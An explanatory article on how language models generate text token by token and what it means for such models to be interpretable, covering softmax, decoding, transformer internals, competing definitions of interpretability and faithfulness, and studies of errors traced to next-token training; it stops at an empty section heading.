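# Interpretability of next-token prediction: what it means for a language model to be understandable to people

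## How a language model writes text one token at a time

A language model is a computer program that takes text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which produce replies by repeating this calculation many times. Interpretability is, roughly, how well a person can understand how or why a model produces its outputs.

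A language model is hard to understand because no programmer wrote its rules. An automatic training procedure sets its parameters, which are the numbers used in its calculations. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and learned from over 15 trillion tokens of text (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Anyone can download those parameters, but a person who read through them would learn almost nothing about why the model wrote a particular sentence.

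### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. In English, a token is usually a whole word, often with the space before it, but rarer words are split into pieces, and words in other languages are split more. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12 words of a German title by Einstein, including three for *Trägheit* ("inertia"). A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens available to it, each with an index number. One index in Jurafsky and Martin's examples is 104,807, so that vocabulary must have more than a hundred thousand entries.

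Given the text so far, the model computes a logit for each entry: a raw score, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponentials are positive, and dividing each by their total makes the results add up to 1.

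The table uses an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, the opening "So long and thanks for". The upper half shows three of their candidate tokens with the textbook's logits, as if these were the only tokens in the vocabulary. The lower half shows the step for the next token, with invented logits.

| Text so far | Candidate | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So long and thanks for | all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.48 |
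| | the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.36 |
| | your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.16 |
| So long and thanks for all | the | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.80 |
| | your | 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.16 |
| | our | −0.9 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

Suppose the first step produces "all". The program adds it to the text and runs the model again, which gives a new set of logits. If the second step produces "the", the probability of the two-token continuation "all the" is 0.48 × 0.80, or about 0.38. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of an answer of any length is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens already written. This process is called autoregressive generation because each output becomes part of the next input.

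Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If every logit in the upper half of the table rose by 5, the probabilities would stay the same. If only the logit of "the" rose, the probability of "all" would fall, even though the logit of "all" had not changed. Asking why a model favoured a token therefore always involves comparing it with another token, even when nobody states the alternative.

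### Choosing a token

The model's calculation ends with the probabilities. A separate, very short piece of code then picks the token, which it can do in more than one way.

Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest probability. It is deterministic, so the same prompt always gives the same text. Jurafsky and Martin note that people rarely use it with large models, because the text comes out generic and repetitive. It also doesn't reliably find the most probable sequence. Suppose "all" has a probability of 0.48 and its best continuation has 0.60, while "the" has 0.36 and its best continuation has 0.95. Greedy decoding would choose "all", giving a two-token sequence with a probability of 0.48 × 0.60, or about 0.29. The sequence starting with "the" would have a higher probability of 0.36 × 0.95, or about 0.34.

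Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" would come up in about 48 runs out of 100 and "your" in about 16. A real vocabulary contains many unsuitable tokens, each very improbable, but together they are probable enough that sampling occasionally picks one and spoils the sentence. A common remedy is to divide all the logits by a number, the temperature, before applying softmax. Temperatures below 1 widen the gaps between logits and so favour the most probable tokens. In the textbook's version of the example, which has a fourth candidate, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. Very high temperatures push all four probabilities towards 0.25.

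The loop stops when the token drawn is a special one that marks the end of the response, so the process that picks the words of a response also determines how long it is.

### What training adjusts

In the first phase of training, developers run the model over enormous amounts of existing text and have it compute a distribution at every position. Nobody has to label anything, because the document itself contains the right answer. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and the training loss is the average of these penalties:

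$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

With the probabilities in the upper half of the table, the penalty is 0.73 if the document continues with "all" and 1.83 if it continues with "your". The probabilities of the other tokens affect the penalty only indirectly, because all the probabilities must sum to 1. Gradient descent then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty.

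In training, the model predicts each token from the document's actual text, whatever it predicted earlier. If it puts most of its probability on "the" where the document has "all", the next prediction is still based on the text with "all". When the model writes, it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any bad ones.

Post-training adjusts the same parameters further, first with examples of instructions and good responses, and then usually with reinforcement learning. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) describes this second step as training for a high reward on complete responses, with a penalty for diverging from a reference model. The model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities now depend both on which words tend to follow which in existing text and on which complete responses scored well.

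### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text and outputs logits, usually using a design called the transformer. A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, at every position in the text, and each of its layers updates these vectors. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 4,096 numbers at each position and 32 layers.

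At the start, the vector at a position is an embedding, a learned list of numbers that stands for the token there. Each layer then does two things. Attention comes first, and it is the only part of the transformer that moves information between positions. A layer has several attention heads. Each head computes a weight for the current position and for every earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1, and brings over a weighted sum of what it reads at those places. The second part, a feed-forward network, works only on the vector at its own position. Both parts add their results to the vector and leave it in place for the next layer:

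$$x \leftarrow x + \text{attention}(x \text{ here and at earlier positions})$$

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{feedforward}(x \text{ here})$$

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, one matrix multiplication (the unembedding) turns the vector into a logit for each token in the vocabulary.

Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole text. Its logits determine the next token. When the program appends a token, the vectors at earlier positions do not change, and the new position can read from them. The model can therefore use what it computed while producing the third word of a sentence when it produces the tenth.

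The repeated addition helps researchers understand the model. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show that the final logit of a token splits into a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward network and one for the original embedding. A researcher can thus see how much each part directly added to the score of "all". But a head in an early layer may matter mostly because later layers read what it wrote, and its own term in the sum leaves that influence out. The terms also don't show what a head was responding to in the text, so a researcher may know that a head raised the logit of "all" by 0.4 without knowing why.

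### Models with no single next token

Autoregressive language models are the dominant kind, but there are also diffusion language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes their common form. During training, the procedure replaces random tokens in a text with a mask symbol, sometimes a few and sometimes nearly all of them, and the model predicts the originals. The loss is again an average negative log-probability, but only over the masked positions. To write, the model starts from masked positions and fills them in over several passes.

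At each pass the model has a probability distribution for every position that is still blank. There is no single next token whose logits a researcher could examine, so an explanation has to name both the position and the pass. Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues built, uses a mixed design, going through the text block by block from left to right and filling in masked tokens within each block.

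### Four meanings of "why did it write that?"

A user asks a language model "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" and it replies "Charles Darwin". The question "Why did the model write that?" can have at least four meanings, which require different evidence to answer.

Jurafsky and Martin expect "Charles" to have a high probability as the first token, or perhaps "The". Explaining why "Charles" came out ahead means finding which words in the prompt and which parts of the network gave it the highest logit at that step. Ferrando and colleagues group the methods for this under behaviour localization, and they treat decoding the information stored in the network's internal vectors as a separate task. When the token is sampled, the model alone can't fully explain the choice. If "Charles" had a probability of 0.6 and "The" had 0.3, the network produced those probabilities, but a random number determined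 which token the user saw.

A user is more likely to wonder why the whole reply was just a name, rather than a longer answer, than why the model chose a particular token. In the textbook's version of this exchange, the system prompt, which is text the service's operator places before the user's question, asks for concise answers. That is a plausible reason for the short reply. Explaining "Charles" and then "Darwin" could miss this reason entirely, since "Darwin" is almost inevitable after "Charles". The reply was short because, at the next step, the model selected the end-of-response token over every token that would have continued the reply. A 300-token reply has 300 such steps, and each early choice changes the probability distributions at all later steps.

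Jurafsky and Martin report that language models avoid asking clarifying questions and so make wrong assumptions about what people want. A researcher needs to study replies to many prompts to establish or explain a tendency like this. A mechanism found on one prompt may not operate on the others.

Tracing an output through a network shows how the parameters produced it, but explaining why the parameters have those values requires looking at the training text and rewards. An early GPT model given the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" replied "The small dog crossed the road" because it had learned to continue text and had not yet had the training on instructions and responses that makes later models translate. Such training data can be odd. In one preference dataset, used to train a model to favour a "chosen" reply over a "rejected" one, the chosen reply to a question about whether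 ketchup is a smoothie states that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". The rejected reply was "Yes." Finding such examples requires searching the training data, and outsiders do not know the details of how closed models were trained.

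## What it means to call a model interpretable

"Interpretable" has several meanings, so two researchers can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is interpretable. These meanings are easiest to tell apart in a language model much simpler than a transformer.

### A language model that is only a table

A simple language model can be a table with a row and a column for each token in a vocabulary of 50,000. The entry in the row for "for" and the column for "all" is the probability that "all" comes next when the latest token is "for". To write, a program draws each new token using the probabilities in the previous token's row.

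Training this model only takes counting. If $C(a,b)$ is the number of times that token $b$ directly follows token $a$ in the training text, the entry is

$$p(b \mid a) = \frac{C(a,b)}{\sum_{c} C(a,c)}$$

If the text contains "for" 1,000 times and "all" comes next in 30 of those places, the entry is 0.03.

The table has 50,000 × 50,000 entries, or 2.5 billion. Each entry has a plain meaning, but a person reading one per second without stopping would need about 79 years to read them all.

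The table also produces poor text because it uses only the latest token. It gives the same probabilities after "So long and thanks for" as after "The police are looking for". A table covering every combination of two preceding tokens would have 125 trillion entries and would take about four million years to read. A transformer can use thousands of preceding tokens because it computes its probabilities instead of storing them. But nobody can put its parameters into words the way they can with the table's entries.

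### Understanding how a model works

People who call a model interpretable often mean that they can understand how it works. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) calls this transparency and distinguishes it from after-the-fact explanations, which may be useful without showing how the model works. A person might understand the whole model, its parts, or the algorithm that trained it.

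In the strictest sense, a person understands a whole model if they can take an input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability, though experimenters now mostly use the word more loosely, for how well a person can predict a model's output by any method. Lipton points out that a model can be large even when each prediction takes little work. A decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, may contain thousands of questions but use only a dozen for any one prediction. The pair table is an extreme case, since finding any probability in it takes a single lookup.

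The parts of a model are transparent only if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton calls this decomposability and warns that the explanations can be fragile. The meaning of a weight can depend on which other inputs the model uses. For example, in a linear model that predicts flu risk from a weighted sum of facts about a patient, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes factors such as old age. This is presumably because older people are both more likely to get vaccinated and more vulnerable to flu.

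Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even with new data. They have no such proof for deep neural networks, and Lipton adds that nobody can guarantee in advance that the training methods will work on a new problem.

The table below applies these tests to the pair table and to Llama 3.1 405B, the transformer with 405 billion parameters.

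| | Pair table | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read every number, at one a second | About 79 years | About 12,800 years |
| Work needed to find one probability by hand | One lookup | Hundreds of billions of multiplications |
| Meaning of a single number | How often one token follows another | For most parameters, none that anyone can state |
| Training | Counting, with one possible result | Gradient descent, with no guaranteed result |

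The transformer fails every test, while the pair table fails only if the person has to grasp the whole model. Lipton makes a similar point about linear models, which many researchers had treated as interpretable by definition. A linear model with thousands of elaborately engineered inputs may be harder to follow than a compact neural network, so anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which definition they are using.

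People fail these tests too. Nobody can work through the activity of a doctor's neurons, but patients ask doctors for reasons and find the answers useful.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Lipton classes the reasons a doctor gives as post hoc explanations. For a model, these can be a verbal account, a picture of what the model has learned, a highlighted input, or a comparison with similar cases, such as other tumours that the model treats as alike. Developers can add such explanations to any model without making it less accurate, but if they adjust the explanations until people like them, the results may be convincing but misleading. Lipton compares this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

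Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers had been confusing plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Suppose a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and gives the judge a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge will then make a legal decision based on reasons that played no part in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst possible case, and a judge given only the prediction would at least know that the reasons were missing.

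They also argue that people can't judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who knew how the model reached its output wouldn't need one. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanation doesn't help either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system, because they would learn to trust the answer when the highlights looked sensible. But the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

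A test of faithfulness therefore has to involve the model itself. Madsen and colleagues set two conditions. The first is agreement between the explanation and the model's behavior. If an explanation implies that removing the word "thanks" would lower the logit of "all" by 0.4, the researcher removes the word, runs the model again and checks whether the logit falls by roughly that much. The second is validity, which means that training must have prepared the model for inputs with missing words. Otherwise, the change in the logit may only show how the model reacts to a strange input.

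Few explanations would pass such a test on every input. An explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that it will always go wrong on some inputs, and they call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They would prefer that researchers measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. For example, a method might be good enough for film reviews but useless for question answering.

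The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has championed models that are designed to be readable. Some researchers want models advertised this way to undergo the same tests as other models. Some researchers once assumed that attention weights directly showed which words mattered to a model, but experiments cast doubt on this assumption.

### Predicting what a model will do

Another definition of interpretability, which does not refer to the model's workings, is "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result". *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023) takes this definition from a 2016 paper by Kim and others.

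This can change which of the two models counts as more interpretable. Given the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" and a reply that begins with "Charles", almost anyone would predict that Llama's next token is "Darwin". The pair table's prediction depends only on "Charles", so its most probable next token might be "Dickens", or "and", or a comma. A person who could consult the table would always predict its probabilities correctly, but a person without it would often predict its output less accurately than Llama's, because the table's output doesn't follow the way people use language.

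The prediction about Llama, though, comes from knowing who wrote the book. The person has learned nothing about how Llama found the answer and would have no warning of a prompt where it behaves strangely. To show that an explanation helps, an experimenter has to compare people's predictions with and without it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain a system, or to present it, in terms that people can understand. They admit that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive, so most of their proposal concerns how to evaluate one. They describe three levels:

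- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and real tasks. If a model is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, researchers measure whether doctors make better diagnoses with the explanations, and compare the result with the help that doctors get from explanations written by people. This is expensive and slow.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, usually with members of the public. Participants might choose the better of two explanations or predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, which is called forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change in the input to produce a different output.
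- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers measure a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of questions in a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have already validated the kind of model in question.

Parameter count can be a poor measure of interpretability. The pair table has 25 times as many parameters as a transformer with 100 million, but the transformer is harder to interpret because nobody could say what most of its parameters mean.

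Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success on a real task as strong evidence that an explanation works. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighter would also succeed on a real task, though every explanation it gave would be false. Whether that matters depends on why someone wants the explanation. A hospital that only wants fewer wrong diagnoses could use the highlighter, or a light that turns green whenever the model is likely to be right. But a judge who has to give reasons for a sentence needs a faithful explanation, even if an unfaithful one would improve decisions on average.

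### What people want from an explanation

Computer scientists have given less attention to the psychological question of what people count as an explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tim Miller reviewed what philosophers and psychologists had found and concluded that explanations between people are contrastive and selective. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of another event they had expected. In answering, people pick out one or two causes from a very large number.

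Contrastive explanations suit language models because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Why a model predicts "all" rather than "the" is a separate question from why it predicts "all" rather than "your" at the same step, since a word in the prompt might raise the logit of "all" relative to "your" without changing the difference between "all" and "the".

Selection is harder to reconcile with faithfulness. Nearly all of Llama's 405 billion parameters take part in computing the logit of "all", far too many for an explanation to cover individually. A good short answer might be that "So long and thanks for" is the beginning of a Douglas Adams title, *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish*. If the model's memory of the title did raise the logit, this answer is faithful, though incomplete. But whoever selects the causes can choose the ones that sound best, and a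 listener has no way to tell. Minor influences can be left out harmlessly, but omitting a major one because it is embarrassing would mislead the listener even if everything in the explanation were true.

Some properties of a text that could be chosen to explain a model's prediction accompany it without influencing it. Zhao and colleagues compare them to ice cream sales, which rise with sunburns because hot, sunny weather increases both. To test whether a property influences the prediction, they remove the property from the model's internal activity and measure how much the prediction changes.

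### Explaining the mechanism

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from the puzzle that researchers don't understand a neural network even when they have full access to it. They know every parameter, can compute the output for any input, and can alter any internal number as precisely as they like. A physicist with the same access to the universe would know every particle and be able to move each one at will.

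Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr to describe what is missing from our understanding of language models. At the implementation level, a transformer multiplies matrices, which researchers understand almost completely. At the algorithmic level, it follows some procedure, and at the computational level, that procedure serves some goal. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain the algorithmic and computational levels by studying the network's internals. Under their definition, its explanations must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

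A model-level explanation covers the neural network and the probabilities it computes, but not the software around it. It can explain the probability the network assigns to "Charles", but not why a random draw picks "The" instead.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish ontic explanations, which refer to things that exist in the network, from epistemic explanations, which may use convenient simplifications that match nothing in it. "The model pretends to be a librarian" might help a user predict the model's replies, but it would be ontic only if something in the network corresponded to the pretence.

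A causal-mechanistic explanation must trace how causes produce the output step by step, with no gaps. Correlations, general laws (such as the rules of universal grammar that some linguists propose), and statements of purpose don't qualify. For example, saying that the heart is there to pump blood doesn't explain how it works.

An explanation is falsifiable if an experiment could show it to be wrong. The claim that an attention head "helps with meaning" is hard to refute, but it is easy to check the claim that the logit of "all" will fall below the logit of "the" if that head stops working.

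Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's internal activity, layer by layer. For example, one program could add two-digit numbers by looking up the answer in a stored list of 8,100 sums, while another could add the units, carry if necessary, and add the tens. Their outputs would be identical, so comparing them could not reveal which program was running.

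Jacovi and Goldberg found that many earlier tests of faithfulness relied on the assumption, often unstated, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two adding programs show that this assumption can be false, so a researcher who wants to know the mechanism has to look at what happens between input and output.

The pair table easily meets all these demands, since its only mechanism is looking up an entry. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression. In their view, a person understands a set of observations when they can reproduce or predict it from a shorter account. A printout of the table describes it perfectly but compresses nothing. A reader would learn more from the rule "After a preposition, the most likely tokens are articles and pronouns", even though it is wrong about some rows.

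For a transformer, there may be no such short account that people could follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise the possibility of alien concepts, which a network uses but no person could grasp. They conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour. They say the field needs this to be true, but they don't argue that it is. If it is false, mechanistic interpretability could still explain some behaviours, but it would never give a general understanding of the model.

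### Interpretability, explainability and interfaces

Some writers, including Jacovi and Goldberg, use "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Others distinguish them, but in different ways. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses "interpretability" for understanding how language models operate in general, and "explainability" for finding out why a model produced a specific output.

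*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes an older distinction between interpretability and explainability. A model is interpretable if a person can understand its workings without additional methods, as with a small decision tree. Explainability is for models so complex that people need such methods. Research into the insides of a transformer would belong to explainability in this older usage, but to interpretability in the usage that Ziems and colleagues prefer. Atakishiyev and colleagues write that how a language model predicts the next token "is not generally understandable by humans".

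Explanations of how and explanations of why can overlap. Supporters of causal-mechanistic explanation believe that researchers explain why something happened by showing how it happened. If they are right, a full account of how Llama works on one prompt would also explain why it wrote "Charles". The distinction matters more when that account is long and the user has one question, because someone then has to select the part of the mechanism that answers it.

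Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs define interpretability in terms of the interface between a model and a person, meaning the structures that let the person inspect, evaluate, understand and act on what the model does. They say the person should be able to find out, for any output, what in the input mattered, which topics or ideas inside the model contributed, and which training texts resemble the output. They don't claim that those texts caused the output.

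A model could meet this definition even if people didn't understand most of its parameters. Madsen and colleagues say they aren't promising an understanding of every neuron and attention head in Steerling-8B, the model they built along these lines. The pair table would not meet the definition, even though a person can inspect every entry. Its predictions always depend only on the latest token, and a search of the training text would find the places where "all" follows "for", but the table contains no topics or ideas for a person to examine.

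An interface of this kind can mislead people if its labels are incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a part of the model labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The system might correctly report how much this part raised a logit, but a person reading the label would still misunderstand why the logit rose.

### Krishnan's case against interpretability

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that interpretability is often not what we need. She argued that the word and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a given technical property amounts to interpretability. She also argued that people usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination, and that treating the lack of interpretability as the problem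 makes them overlook other ways to achieve those goals.

Suppose a company uses a language model to score job applications and worries that the model favours men. The company could submit the same applications under men's and women's names and compare the scores. A large gap would be good evidence of discrimination, even if no one understood the model's internal workings.

The word "interpretable" is vague, as Lipton complained, but each of the narrower definitions is clear enough to test. The pair table meets some of them but not others.

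The argument about ends is stronger, and Doshi-Velez and Kim had accepted part of it three years earlier. They say that systems for sorting post or preventing aircraft collisions don't need explanations, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied the problem and tested the system thoroughly. They think explanations become necessary when people can't completely specify what they want. The company in the example thought to test for gender, but might not have thought of gaps in employment or the style of English written in a particular country.

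Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The lower risk was probably accurate, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them survived. Test data from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. But if doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatic patients might have lost the treatment that was keeping them alive. Someone who reads "asthma lowers the risk" in the model can see this danger immediately. To find it by testing, they would first have to suspect asthma and then work out what would happen under different treatment.

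Krishnan's argument is therefore strongest where people can name the harm and measure it directly, because a good test then usually takes less work than an explanation. It is weaker for a chat assistant, which has to respond to any text, because no one can list all the ways it might fail. Her argument also applies only to people who want interpretability as a means to something else. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that people will learn new science by studying what networks have learned, and for that purpose understanding the network is the goal.

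### Understandable to whom, and for what?

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the explanation a person needs depends on their time, their expertise, and the scope of their question. A nurse at a bedside has seconds or minutes, while a scientist studying a large dataset may be happy to spend days. Experts can take in more at once than beginners because they already have concepts for large parts of the problem. Someone refused a loan wants the reason for that decision, while someone checking for bias needs to know the pattern across all decisions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that a rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, but guaranteeing its safety would require a much more precise one.

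The pair table shows how much the purpose matters. A person who wants to know why the table favoured "all" after "for" can get the full answer in a second. A developer who wants to know whether it could ever produce a threat has a far harder job, since a threat may consist entirely of harmless pairs. The developer would have to follow chains of entries through the table, and knowing what every entry means wouldn't reduce the number of chains.

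The people who need to understand a deployed language model may not be its users. Ziems and colleagues list the workers who label data, the developers, the users, and people the model affects indirectly. One of their examples is a model that helps doctors write clinical notes. If a note lists a penicillin allergy, the doctor needs to know whether that came from something the patient said. The developer needs to know how often the model adds allergies that nobody mentioned, and what in the network or its training causes this. The patient may never see the model but has the most to lose if the note is wrong, and needs an explanation clear enough to help them challenge it.

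## What "it predicts the next token" explains, and what it leaves out

The usual one-sentence explanation of a language model is that it predicts the next token, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) still introduces the subject this way. This is true of every autoregressive model, including the pair table from the previous section, so it can't explain why Llama writes so much better than the table does. It also doesn't show by itself that a model can't know, understand or plan anything, although people often add the word "just" and conclude that it does. That conclusion needs a further argument, and the existing arguments are weaker than they look. But the training task does explain some of a model's behaviour, including mistakes that would otherwise seem bizarre.

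### What a model literally does

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues called a language model "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". On this view, a language model is like a parrot that says "Polly wants a cracker" without knowing what the words mean, but on a larger scale. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes their description but holds that current models are surely more than stochastic parrots.

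*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) points out that this claim about meaning doesn't follow from the claim about prediction. A system that predicts words might use their meanings to do it, whereas parrots copy sounds without predicting anything.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) uses prompts with obvious continuations to show what next-token prediction involves. A model will probably complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". The first completion is a fact about the world, the second is a fact about a novel, and the third is just part of a nursery rhyme. The model produces all three the same way, by computing which words are likely to come next given the text it learned from.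 A high probability for "Neil Armstrong" is therefore direct evidence of how people write and only indirect evidence of who first walked on the Moon.

Shanahan also distinguishes the model from the program around it. A bare model may not answer a question, since many other kinds of text could follow it. Developers can fix this by placing a hidden passage before the user's words. The passage describes a conversation with a clever and knowledgeable AI agent and includes a few sample questions and answers, which makes an answer the most likely continuation.

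Shanahan concludes that the bare model has no beliefs. People say that an encyclopedia contains knowledge, but nobody thinks it believes anything. One objection is that training may have produced internal mechanisms that people could fairly call knowledge. Shanahan replies that no such mechanism could be sensitive to truth, because the model has nothing outside its text to check the words against. This seems too strong. A network that had learned to multiply would give correct answers to problems that appear nowhere in its training text, and the mechanism that produced them would be sensitive to truth. His point about checking is stronger, because a bare model can't find out whether it was right.

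Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, denies that he meant language models are just next-token predictors, as many readers, including Grzankowski and colleagues, had thought. He now wishes he had written that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction instead of "reduced to" it. His subject is when the word "belief" fits. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, and may change their mind. A program that only exchanges text with a user can't do this, so he would not say it has beliefs in the full sense. He becomes less cautious about the word as developers add images, web pages, the ability to run code, and finally a robot body.

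His argument therefore applies less to an assistant that can look things up than to the model inside it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that current models work by next-token prediction, but recommends specifying the whole deployed system, including its tools and how it chooses tokens. One of its examples, GeneGPT, connects a language model to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The network inside GeneGPT still only predicts tokens, but some of those tokens form database queries, and the answers are added to the text it predicts from.

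### Failures that follow from the training task

The best evidence that the phrase explains something is that researchers have used it to predict mistakes. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started from the idea that knowing what problem an animal evolved to solve helps biologists predict its strengths and explain its weaknesses. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year, have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on buried food. People get back pain partly because they walk upright on a spine that evolved for four legs. McCoy and colleagues asked what similar weaknesses to expect in a system trained mainly to predict words in internet text.

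They reasoned with Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one that maximises

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

Suppose the task is to decode a message written in rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Only one sentence fits the message, so the first factor alone should determine the answer. But a trained network rarely learns the cipher perfectly, so several sentences keep some probability. The second factor then favours the one that looks most like ordinary English.

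An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Based on the cipher alone, the model scores the correct sentence 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. But if the wrong sentence is 20 times more common in English, multiplying each score by the sentence's relative frequency gives 0.9 for the correct sentence and 2 for the wrong one, so the model will favor the wrong one. McCoy and colleagues use this multiplication to describe the problem the network was trained to solve, which is an explanation at what David Marr called the computational level. They don't claim that the network carries out the multiplication.

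They made three predictions about tasks where probability should be irrelevant. Models would do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones. Models would also do better when the correct answer was probable text and, to a lesser extent, when the input was.

To test these predictions, they gave eleven tasks to the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with the temperature set to 0. Their high-probability text was 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length to make medium-probability sentences ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled the words of those sentences to make low-probability ones ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

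| Task | What differed | Accuracy in the easier case | Accuracy in the harder case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | How common the version of Pig Latin is | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a message in rot-13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 decoded a message in a cipher with the rare shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct decoding was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

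GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that were each a single token, so it had the letters available. This is evidence against blaming the models' cipher errors on their reading text in chunks rather than letters.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some problems are harder for these models than others, not that the models can't solve them. They used plain prompts, although asking for step-by-step work can greatly raise accuracy, and they noticed that GPT-4's chat interface was much better at reversing words than the version they tested. They left the effects of later training, on instructions and human preferences, for future work.

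This is still a good explanation by the standards of the previous section. It could have turned out false, and it is contrastive because it explains to a user why the model failed on this message and not on another of the same length. It doesn't identify the attention heads or layers that turned a remark about planning into one about the apocalypse.

This explanation depends surprisingly little on the word "next". The experiments varied how common the text was but tested only models trained to predict the next token, so they offer no comparison with other training tasks. A diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens, also learns which sentences are common, and the argument from Bayes' rule would apply to it just as well. The results are strong evidence that a model's accuracy depends on the statistics of the text it learned from, but weaker evidence that predicting from left to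 right causes that dependence.

### The same tests on a reasoning model

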